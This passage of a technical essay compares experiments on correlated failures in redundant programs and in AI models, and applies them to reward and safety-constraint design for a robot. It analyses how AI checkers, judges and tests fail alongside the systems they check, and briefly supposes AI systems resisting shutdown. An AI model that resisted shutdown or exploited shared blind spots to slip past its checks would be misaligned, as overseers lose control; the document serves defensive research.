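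Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that a model associates with concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only clear failure mode the two share is that good behaviour may not carry over from training, which affects six of the seven techniques. It is still unknown whether debate works in practice and whether the two methods can be combined.

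These classifications are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are sometimes inconsistent. In the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes of iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, but in the text Dung and Mai write that those systems may be prone to both. The table contains no probabilities, so no one can calculate a correlation from it. Like a hard task in Eckhardt and Lee's model, a failure mode in Dung and Mai's sense makes failure more likely, but not certain, for every technique it affects.

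Dung and Mai conclude that layered defence needs techniques that work together in one system, are each meant to be sufficient alone, and don't all fail under the same conditions. They argue that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual failure modes over one that fails less often but shares its failures with the rest. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve so developers can switch to them if, for example, AI systems begin to resist being shut down.

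## Experiments with many versions of one program

Probability models such as Eckhardt and Lee's predict that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers have tested this by having many authors each write a version of the same program and counting how often the versions fail on the same input. Students wrote the programs in the best-known experiment, from the 1980s, and language models wrote them in two studies from 2026.

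### Twenty-seven students and a launch decision

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a version of the same program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. For each input, it outputs 241 yes-or-no values, including the launch decision.

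The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from every program. They then ran all the programs on one million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

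Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs. To find how many joint failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, this is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

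The first product is the probability that no program fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, the formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

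Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs, so if the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs. As a safeguard for the Virginia program, the Irvine program would have had a conditional miss rate of 100 per cent, even though it was right on 99.9 per cent of all inputs.

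About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail on 37 inputs and another on 231, including those 37. Knight and Leveson thought the students had misunderstood some of the geometry and numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

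Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors caused correlated failures because some special inputs were difficult for several parts of the solution. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* analyzed 20 programs from another experiment and found that both related and unrelated errors can cause correlated failures.

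### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who co-invented N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their criticisms in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One complaint was that the students had done a casual class project, whereas N-version programming is a rigorous method with its own rules for development and isolation. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. The students' programs also failed less often than those in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson admitted that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. The most experienced Irvine participant, who had worked professionally for more than ten years, made faults whose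 failures correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience.

The critics also thought 200 tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment. They added that more testing might not have helped. Shimeall and Leveson had found in 1988 that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. The people who design the tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

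Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. The UCLA group had used a 64-page specification for a later experiment with flight-control software. According to Knight and Leveson, it was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less freedom.

The critics relied mainly on the same UCLA experiment, which had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA project had tested this with 20 programs from four universities, and its researchers, who included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected independence.

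The reply is convincing about independence, but it does not settle how much N-version programming helps. Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless. By their figures, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program.

Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote a study that gave better evidence for the method. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) tested navigation programs written by 34 student teams in Hong Kong on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed. The other four had 4,731 failures in total, but only 57 inputs made two programs fail together. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 63 such inputs, so there was no overall excess of shared failures. But one pair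 shared 25 failures where about 8 would be expected, and another shared none where about 17 would be expected. Four failing programs are also too few to show that correlation is usually absent.

Cai and colleagues estimated that voting among three programs made failures 900 to 20,000 times rarer. The estimate is too high because it counts each pair of programs that fail together in only one group of three, when each pair belongs to 32 such groups. A corrected count makes failures about 460 times rarer, which is still a large improvement. Cai and colleagues credited the good results to a stable specification, better training and a cleaner development process. This partly supports the critics' view that the process matters.

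### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch specification to five coding-agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The systems ran 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests then ran on a million random inputs.

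More than half of these programs (27) never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different languages and agent systems did not prevent these shared failures. Among programs that failed at least once, 55 per cent of pairs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 per cent of pairs from the same system.

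Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger. Suppose the outer two points are 4 metres apart and the third is halfway between them, 40 centimetres off the line. The smallest circle has a radius of 2 metres, but the circumcircle has a radius of 5.2 metres. A program that used the circumcircle would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.5 metres.

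Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle error looks more like a shared misconception, since the requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear. The researchers did find an ambiguity in how to compare angles at limited precision, but it affected other conditions. Clarifying the specification would remove an ambiguity but might not correct a habit of using the wrong formula.

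### Why voting helped when failures were correlated

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did. On average, a group failed on 130.99 inputs, compared with 387.44 for a single program, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The table compares this experiment with the one from 1986. The last five rows are calculated from the published counts, and all failure numbers are per million inputs.

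| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| When one program fails, chance that a random second one does too | 1.8% | 14.7% |
| Same, if failures were independent | 0.05% | 0.03% |
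| Average failures of a majority of three | 37 | 131 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average joint failures of two programs | 13 | 57 |

Voting among three programs removes any error that only one of them makes, so it can help even when failures are far from independent. In the 2026 experiment, a single bad program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the average. The other programs in its group outvote almost all of its errors, which explains most of the improvement.

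Voting can't remove an error that two members share. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of these programs would then fail on all 419, and such groups make up 31 per cent of the total. The worst groups did fail on exactly 419 inputs, so they were no better than a typical program with the circle error. Most other groups never failed.

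The agents' programs were more reliable than the students' when used alone, but less reliable in voting groups of three. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of 3. An agent's program was less likely to contain a mistake, but the mistakes it did contain were more likely to appear in other agents' programs too.

This comparison covers only one problem, and each combination of agent system, model and language produced only one program. The 1986 programmers may also have been unusually error-prone, since Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates. Newer models may make different mistakes.

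### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems. They had excluded problems that nearly all or hardly any model-written programs solved. Twelve models each wrote five solutions to every problem for each combination of five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. One prompt only stated the task, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.

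The researchers excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. The average overlap was 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

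To measure how much this correlation reduces the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues defined redundancy effectiveness as the actual improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Suppose single programs solve 80 per cent of problems, and voting would raise this to 90 per cent if failures were independent. If voting raises it only to 84.3 per cent, it has gained 4.3 of the possible 10 points, so its effectiveness is 0.43. A value of 1 would mean that correlation doesn't reduce the improvement at all, and a value of 0 that voting brings no improvement.

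| How the three programs were chosen | Alike | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The overall value was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Using different models made the largest difference. Changing the prompt barely helped, even though one prompt asked for unusual solutions. Voting among three programs raised the share of solved problems from 88 to 90 per cent.

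Effectiveness depended heavily on which models were paired. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three, the highest of any pair. But no combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98 per cent of problems after the basic tests, compared with 97 per cent when its programs voted with GPT-4.1-mini's. Ron and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since none of the Codex programs they tested failed.

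Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs and found that programs failing on different tests often shared an underlying mistake. One problem was to decide whether values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of checking overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the layout.

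The estimate of how programs would perform if they failed independently assumes that all tests are equally hard. Part of the measured correlation may therefore reflect differences in test difficulty rather than similar reasoning, although separating ordinary tests from edge cases reduces this problem. The study also left out the largest models. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but repeated attempts by one strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

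### From voting programs to a reward and a constraint

All the programs in these experiments try to compute the same function, so a voter can compare their answers. A voter can't compare a reward with a constraint this way, because they compute different functions. A correct reward can score a fast route highly even though a correct constraint forbids it. Such a disagreement isn't a sign of error, and the constraint overrides the reward.

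When the constraint has a veto, a faulty reward can't override a correct constraint the way two faulty programs can outvote a correct third. Knight and Leveson mention a closer parallel from Swedish railways, which ran two programs to control signals and switched the signals to red if the results differed. Such a system lets an error through only if both programs fail on the same input. In the 2026 experiment, this happened on 57 inputs in a million for an average pair, while a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, either program can stop the trains by mistake.

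The gains from voting therefore don't apply to safety constraints, and neither the drop from 387 to 131 failures nor the effectiveness of 0.43 is an estimate of how much harm a constraint would prevent. The advantage of using only the best model doesn't apply either. Weak programs can outvote a strong one, but a weak constraint added to a good one can't permit anything the good one forbids, although it may cause unnecessary stops.

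Shared misreadings do carry over when the reward and the constraint use the same idea. Suppose a robot must slow down whenever three people fit inside a circle of radius 2.5 metres. The reward subtracts points for driving fast near such a group, and the constraint forbids it. Three packers stand almost in a row, like the three points in the earlier example. If the model uses the circumcircle in both, it gets a radius of 5.2 metres, so the reward subtracts nothing and the constraint does not apply. A constraint that did not need the circle, such as a fixed speed limit near any person, would not have this fault.

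The findings about hard cases probably apply to rewards and constraints too, but less reliably. Brilliant and colleagues' finding is the most relevant, because it involved different errors in different parts of a program. For example, three people almost in a line could cause errors in several geometric calculations at once. The higher overlap on edge cases also suggests that a safety constraint is most likely to fail in unusual situations, where the reward is also more likely to be wrong. However, all these errors occurred in programs for the same task, whereas a reward and a constraint may be hard to get right in different situations.

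Testing each function separately may not remove the errors they share. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests might mainly catch faults that only one programmer makes and miss those that several make. The circle error affected 419 inputs in a million, so 200 random tests would reveal it only about 8 per cent of the time. A test suite for a constraint could just as easily miss a gap of that size, and training could then lead the robot into the gap.

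The group in Nogueira and colleagues' study closest to one model writing both functions is the set of programs written by a single model, which was the least effective. Their results also give little reason to expect that telling the same model to think differently would make its constraint independent of its reward. But they changed only the wording of the prompt. Asking for a constraint instead of a reward changes the task itself, which could have a larger effect.

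More direct evidence comes from models that write both a program and its tests, which are different functions, as a reward and a constraint are. When the model has seen a faulty program, its tests often accept the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) adds that common ways of evaluating tests give these tests good scores, because a test that expects the wrong answer still passes and runs the faulty code. A constraint that shared the reward's fault would also score well if people judged it by how well it agreed with the reward.

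*Who Verifies the Builder?* reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, such as a room-booking system, along with tests for them. The researchers then put 46 faults into correct versions of the services. The model's original tests caught 85.1 per cent of the faults. The same model caught 95.4 per cent when it started a new conversation and wrote tests both before and after seeing the program. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1 per cent in that role, no more than the original tests. Because the experiment used only one model from a different provider, this result could reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task.

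The original tests missed faults because they left some behaviour unchecked. Claude's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the missed faults did not come from a misreading common to the tests and the program. The experiment therefore shows that a new conversation can reduce oversights, but it can't show how often a misunderstanding in one function would reappear in the other.

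## Shared errors across models from different developers

A company worried that one model will make the same mistake in both the reward and the constraint could have another developer's model write the constraint. Several studies have measured how often different models' errors coincide, though they tested exam questions, forecasts and judgements of other models' answers rather than rewards and constraints.

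### The same wrong answer from two models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The HuggingFace dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the Helm dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models rated the fit between résumé and job description in 1,800 pairs.

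When two models both got a question on the Helm leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Helm questions have three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choices.

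On Helm, having the same developer raised the expected match rate by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different developers would match about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added 7.6. In the résumé data, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

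These match rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. They show that when two models both fail, they often fail in the same way, as they would if they shared a misreading. A company can't use them to work out the conditional miss rate, which is how often the second model fails when the first one has.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that removes this effect. For questions with $n$ options, it is

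$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the average probability that the two models pick the same option. It uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar. The terms $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct answer. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that the models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other options.

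Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of questions with four options. Independent models would agree on 65.3 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If these two agree on 80 per cent, CAPA is 0.42, meaning their agreement beyond chance is 42 per cent of the maximum possible.

Goel and colleagues had nine models act as judges, marking other models' written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because weak models resemble a strong judge less. After a correction for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right and 67 per cent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on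 the multiple-choice version of the questions.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. If that holds for code, a company that picks the two best models available may get two with unusually similar errors.

### Three forecasters and one outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 across the three pairs of models, with a mean of 0.77.

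The models might have seen some outcomes in their training data, so Spiro removed the 154 questions on which all three were right and extremely confident. The mean correlation on the remaining questions was 0.78.

Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, a range taken from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. But those people did not answer these questions, and the formula itself produces high correlations because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 30 per cent of questions end in yes, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

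$$\frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.04} = 0.84$$

Two people guessing at random would therefore score higher than the three models did, so the 0.77 figure is not good evidence that the models share blind spots. A fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same questions.

Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of shared errors, because independent errors would not usually be in the same direction.

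### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

The main objection to this research is that models' errors also coincide when a question is hard for any model or when its official answer is wrong. In those cases, raw correlations overstate how many blind spots the models share.

Hard tasks and wrong answer keys have different consequences for safety. When a hard task makes both the reward and the constraint fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, the robot can still hurt someone. Difficulty therefore belongs in the conditional miss rate, although a company can't remove it by switching developers. A wrong answer key, by contrast, records errors where the models haven't failed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, lists a flawed question about a tax penalty that only one model got "right".

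Label errors can also make better models appear to have more correlated errors. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels on a set of two-option questions are wrong, and two models make mistakes independently. If each model is really wrong on 20 per cent of questions, their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.10. If each is really wrong on only 3 per cent, the correlation is about 0.59, because most of their measured errors are then correct answers to mislabelled questions.

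In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judgements. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

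Hossain and colleagues tried to correct for difficulty by measuring how well weaker models did on each pair, which left the average correlation between leading models almost unchanged, at 0.47. However, the pairs that are hard for weak models may not be the ones that are hard for strong models. Hossain and colleagues also reversed up to 10 per cent of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But the judges in that check had an average accuracy of about 63 per cent, and label errors matter much less at that level. The calculation above gives nearly the same accuracy and correlation as the leading models had, assuming only independent mistakes and 5 per cent wrong labels.

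The second test is harder to explain by wrong labels. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, the three models were 71 per cent accurate and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If the models made mistakes independently, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce those numbers. The models might instead share a view of safety that differs from the labels, which would be a problem for safety constraints if the labels were right.

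Questions with numerical answers avoid the chance agreement that occurs when models choose from a short list of options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 models answer 529 questions with rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. An audit found possible mistakes in the official answers to 5.5 per cent of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent. Mistakes in the official answers are therefore not the main explanation for the shared errors, though unusually difficult questions could be.

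In multiple-choice tests, one wrong option may attract every model. CAPA counts this as similarity because it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a better baseline for 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models in general. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicted. Test format can also add patterns. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model.

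| Study | Correction for hard questions | Correction for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Partial: counts only questions both models got wrong, but ignores tempting options | None |
| Goel and colleagues | Repeats the comparison for easy and hard questions; similarity changes little | None |
| Spiro | None | Little need, since the outcomes are known events |
| Tieman and Markou | Partial: corrects for tempting options, but not for how often models fail on each question | Partial, through the same baseline |
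| Hossain and colleagues | Adjusts for difficulty to weaker models; little change on RewardBench | Tested only on weaker judges |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | None | Removes questions with suspect answers; little change |

Models from different developers probably share more errors than difficulty and bad labels explain, since some excess remains after several imperfect corrections. None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of its size.

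### Why the models resemble each other

Spiro suggests that overlapping training data is one cause, since developers all train on large parts of the public internet. Few studies can test this directly because most developers don't publish their data. Parikh (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *The One-Word Census*, a study that asked 105 models to name one member of a category. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time. Parikh also tested four open models that had been trained only to predict text. Given about six popular answers per category, these models ranked the most popular one first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. This fits the idea that shared text gives models shared preferences, but it doesn't show which text is responsible.

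There is more direct evidence that similar training methods contribute to shared errors. Developers usually follow text prediction with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. For one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular choice rose from 23 to 54 per cent during this stage, then changed little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in mistakes. The CAPA score between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 without instruction fine-tuning and 0.17 with it. They think the developers may have used similar instruction data, but they didn't test this.

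Not every kind of further training has this effect. When Hossain and colleagues briefly trained three small models with reinforcement learning on preference judgements, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Models trained differently can also have different blind spots. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense problems and concluded that their shared failures depended on both their ability and how they were trained.

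Training on other models' outputs is the least tested of the likely causes. A model that learns from another's answers could also learn its mistakes, so models from two developers could share errors if both learned from a third company's model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Training on outputs could explain the agreement, but so could a shared underlying model.

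### Whether newer models are more alike

Kim and Goel and their colleagues found trends across more and less accurate models, not across older and newer ones. Studies from the second half of 2026 that follow successive releases give mixed results.

Parikh found that newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more popular answers than older ones. Claude models followed the same pattern until their fifth generation, when several gave less popular answers. When Parikh separated small models from large ones, so that a change in size would not be mistaken for a change over time, there was no clear overall trend.

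Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared longer answers from five model families released between 2024 and 2026. Of 21 textual measures that changed significantly, 14 showed growing differences between models. Patel and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite using embeddings, which represent a text's overall meaning as a list of numbers. Qiu and colleagues argue that embeddings exaggerate similarity because they miss differences in detail, wording and layout.

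Neither result settles whether newer models make more similar mistakes. Naming an oak isn't an error, and two constraints written in very different styles can contain the same wrong distance. The high correlation among the leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' experiment is more relevant, but the experiment tested only one set of models at one time.

### A second developer for the constraint

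Using a different model probably helps, but choosing one from a different developer may add little. In the estimation task, switching models lowered the error correlation from 0.906 to 0.591, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families. Among the leading judges on RewardBench, pairs from different developers had a mean correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The partial gains from mixing models in groups of programs also fit this pattern.

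A weaker model's errors can be more independent of a leading model's. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. But the small models were wrong on 34 per cent of pairs, compared with an average of 11 per cent for six leading models. With these figures, the formula for correlated safeguards gives a conditional miss rate of about 43 per cent for a small model that backs up a leading one, compared with about 50 per cent for a second leading model. The small model's independence slightly outweighs its inaccuracy, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

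If rewards and constraints were each wrong on 5 per cent of tasks and their errors were correlated to the same degree, the conditional miss rate would be 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.07 and 58 per cent at 0.56. The true figure could lie outside this range, because all these experiments gave both models the same job rather than having one write rewards and the other write constraints.

A company could narrow the range by testing candidate pairs on tasks with known answers. Tieman and Markou also tried a method that requires less work, using a compression program to compare the patterns in models' ordinary writing. The pairs whose writing differed most shared about half as many excess errors as the most similar pairs. This comparison could help a company choose which pairs to test, but they did not check whether choosing pairs with dissimilar writing makes a combined system safer.

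## Separating who writes the task from who writes the limits

Having a different model write the constraint can keep an error in the reward from recurring there. A company can also control who sees the reward, who writes first and who gives final approval. Accountants and security engineers have long divided work like this to prevent fraud. This works well against a dishonest author, but an honest misreading can still go unnoticed.

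### Built to stop fraud

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rules for federal managers, treats the division of duties as a way to prevent fraud, waste and abuse. For a new computer system, this can mean that different people design it, test it and put it into use, so that no one controls every critical stage. GAO warns that this can't rule out fraud, because employees can act together. If an office has too few staff to divide the work, its managers have to design other controls.

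NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. An organisation must list the duties that need separating and set its access rights to match. For example, the staff who control access to a system should not also control its audit records. The separation is meant to limit the abuse of privileges, especially by someone acting alone.

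Suppose a clerk invents a supplier and enters an invoice for 9,000 dollars. A colleague who gains nothing from the fraud has to release the payment and asks whether the goods arrived, so the clerk now needs an accomplice. Now suppose the supplier is real and Canadian, and the invoice gives the price only in "dollars". Both clerks read this as US dollars, and the company overpays. Neither broke a rule, and the records correctly show that one person entered the invoice and another approved it.

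The tray robot's constraint could pass review in the same way. One model writes the reward and the constraint, and a second model has to approve the constraint. If the second model also interprets `human_dist` as the gap between the robot and the person, it will approve a limit of half a metre as reasonable.

NIST deals with shared errors in controls other than AC-5, so a company could comply fully with AC-5 and have no protection against a common-mode failure. SC-29 calls for a mix of technologies to protect against such failures. AC-4(27) covers filters that inspect data as it moves between security domains, and it counts two filters as independent only if they use different code and different supporting libraries. SA-17(9) has several developers each build a version from the same requirements, much like N-version programming. Diversity is harder to confirm for language models than for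 filters, because anyone with the code can see which library a filter uses, but few outsiders can see what text a model was trained on.

### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have a related practice called independent verification, in which people outside the development team check the software. IEEE standard 1012 (2005) defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test, and report their findings without needing the developers' consent. Financial independence means the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

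Only technical independence directly addresses a shared misreading. The other two kinds stop developers from suppressing a finding or cutting off funding for a check, but checkers who misread the specification in the same way won't find the error in the first place. IEEE warns that when a company checks software with its own staff, they may overlook errors because they share the assumptions or tools that hid those errors from the developers. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a report on the Space Shuttle, describes a similar risk for checkers inside the development team, who may approve a faulty group decision without realising it.

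IEEE asks checkers to use their own tools but lets them share a simulator with the developers if a second one would cost too much. The checkers must then test the simulator for errors that could hide errors in the software. For the tray robot, they could place the robot against a person in the simulator and read `human_dist`. A reading of 0.60 instead of 0 would show that the variable doesn't measure the gap between them.

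*Who Verifies the Builder?* adapts the three kinds of independence to coding agents. For technical independence, the checker works in a separate conversation, without the builder's reasoning or files, and may run on a different model. For managerial independence, the software that runs the builder can't start, configure or stop the checker. The paper proposes replacing financial independence with a rule that the checker's objective must not depend on the builder's success.

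### Six separations for rewards and constraints

Applied to rewards and constraints, these ideas give six separations. The table shows which of the four routes of shared error each one closes.

| Separation | Misreading | Overlooked hazard | Gap in the specification or simulator | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Only if the model's reading varies | Only if its oversights vary | No | Yes, if the reward stays out of it |
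| No sight of the reward code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Constraints written first and frozen | No | No | Partly, by raising questions | Yes |
| Different model | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Different objective | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Human approval | If the person sees what the rule does | If the person knows the workplace | If the person knows the workplace | If the person notices the error |

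A new conversation discards a chance misreading, but it changes nothing if the model misunderstands `human_dist` every time.

The new conversation also has to exclude the reward code, since models' tests caught about 14 per cent of faults when the models could see the faulty program and 25 per cent when they could not. *Who Verifies the Builder?* would also withhold the builder's reasoning and tests, since both contain the builder's interpretation of the task. Whoever writes the constraints still needs the variable names and could be misled by a bad one, so the names should come with a description of how the simulator measures each variable.

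If the constraint comes first, its author has no reward to copy from. Freezing the constraint then prevents anyone from loosening it when the trained robot delivers too few trays. Freezing also preserves any mistake in the constraint, so the company needs a way to correct it when evidence other than low reward shows that it is wrong. The reward's author shouldn't see the constraint code either, because errors in the constraint could then carry over into the reward, as they could in A-LAMP. The reward's author doesn't need that code, since a separate mechanism enforces the constraint.

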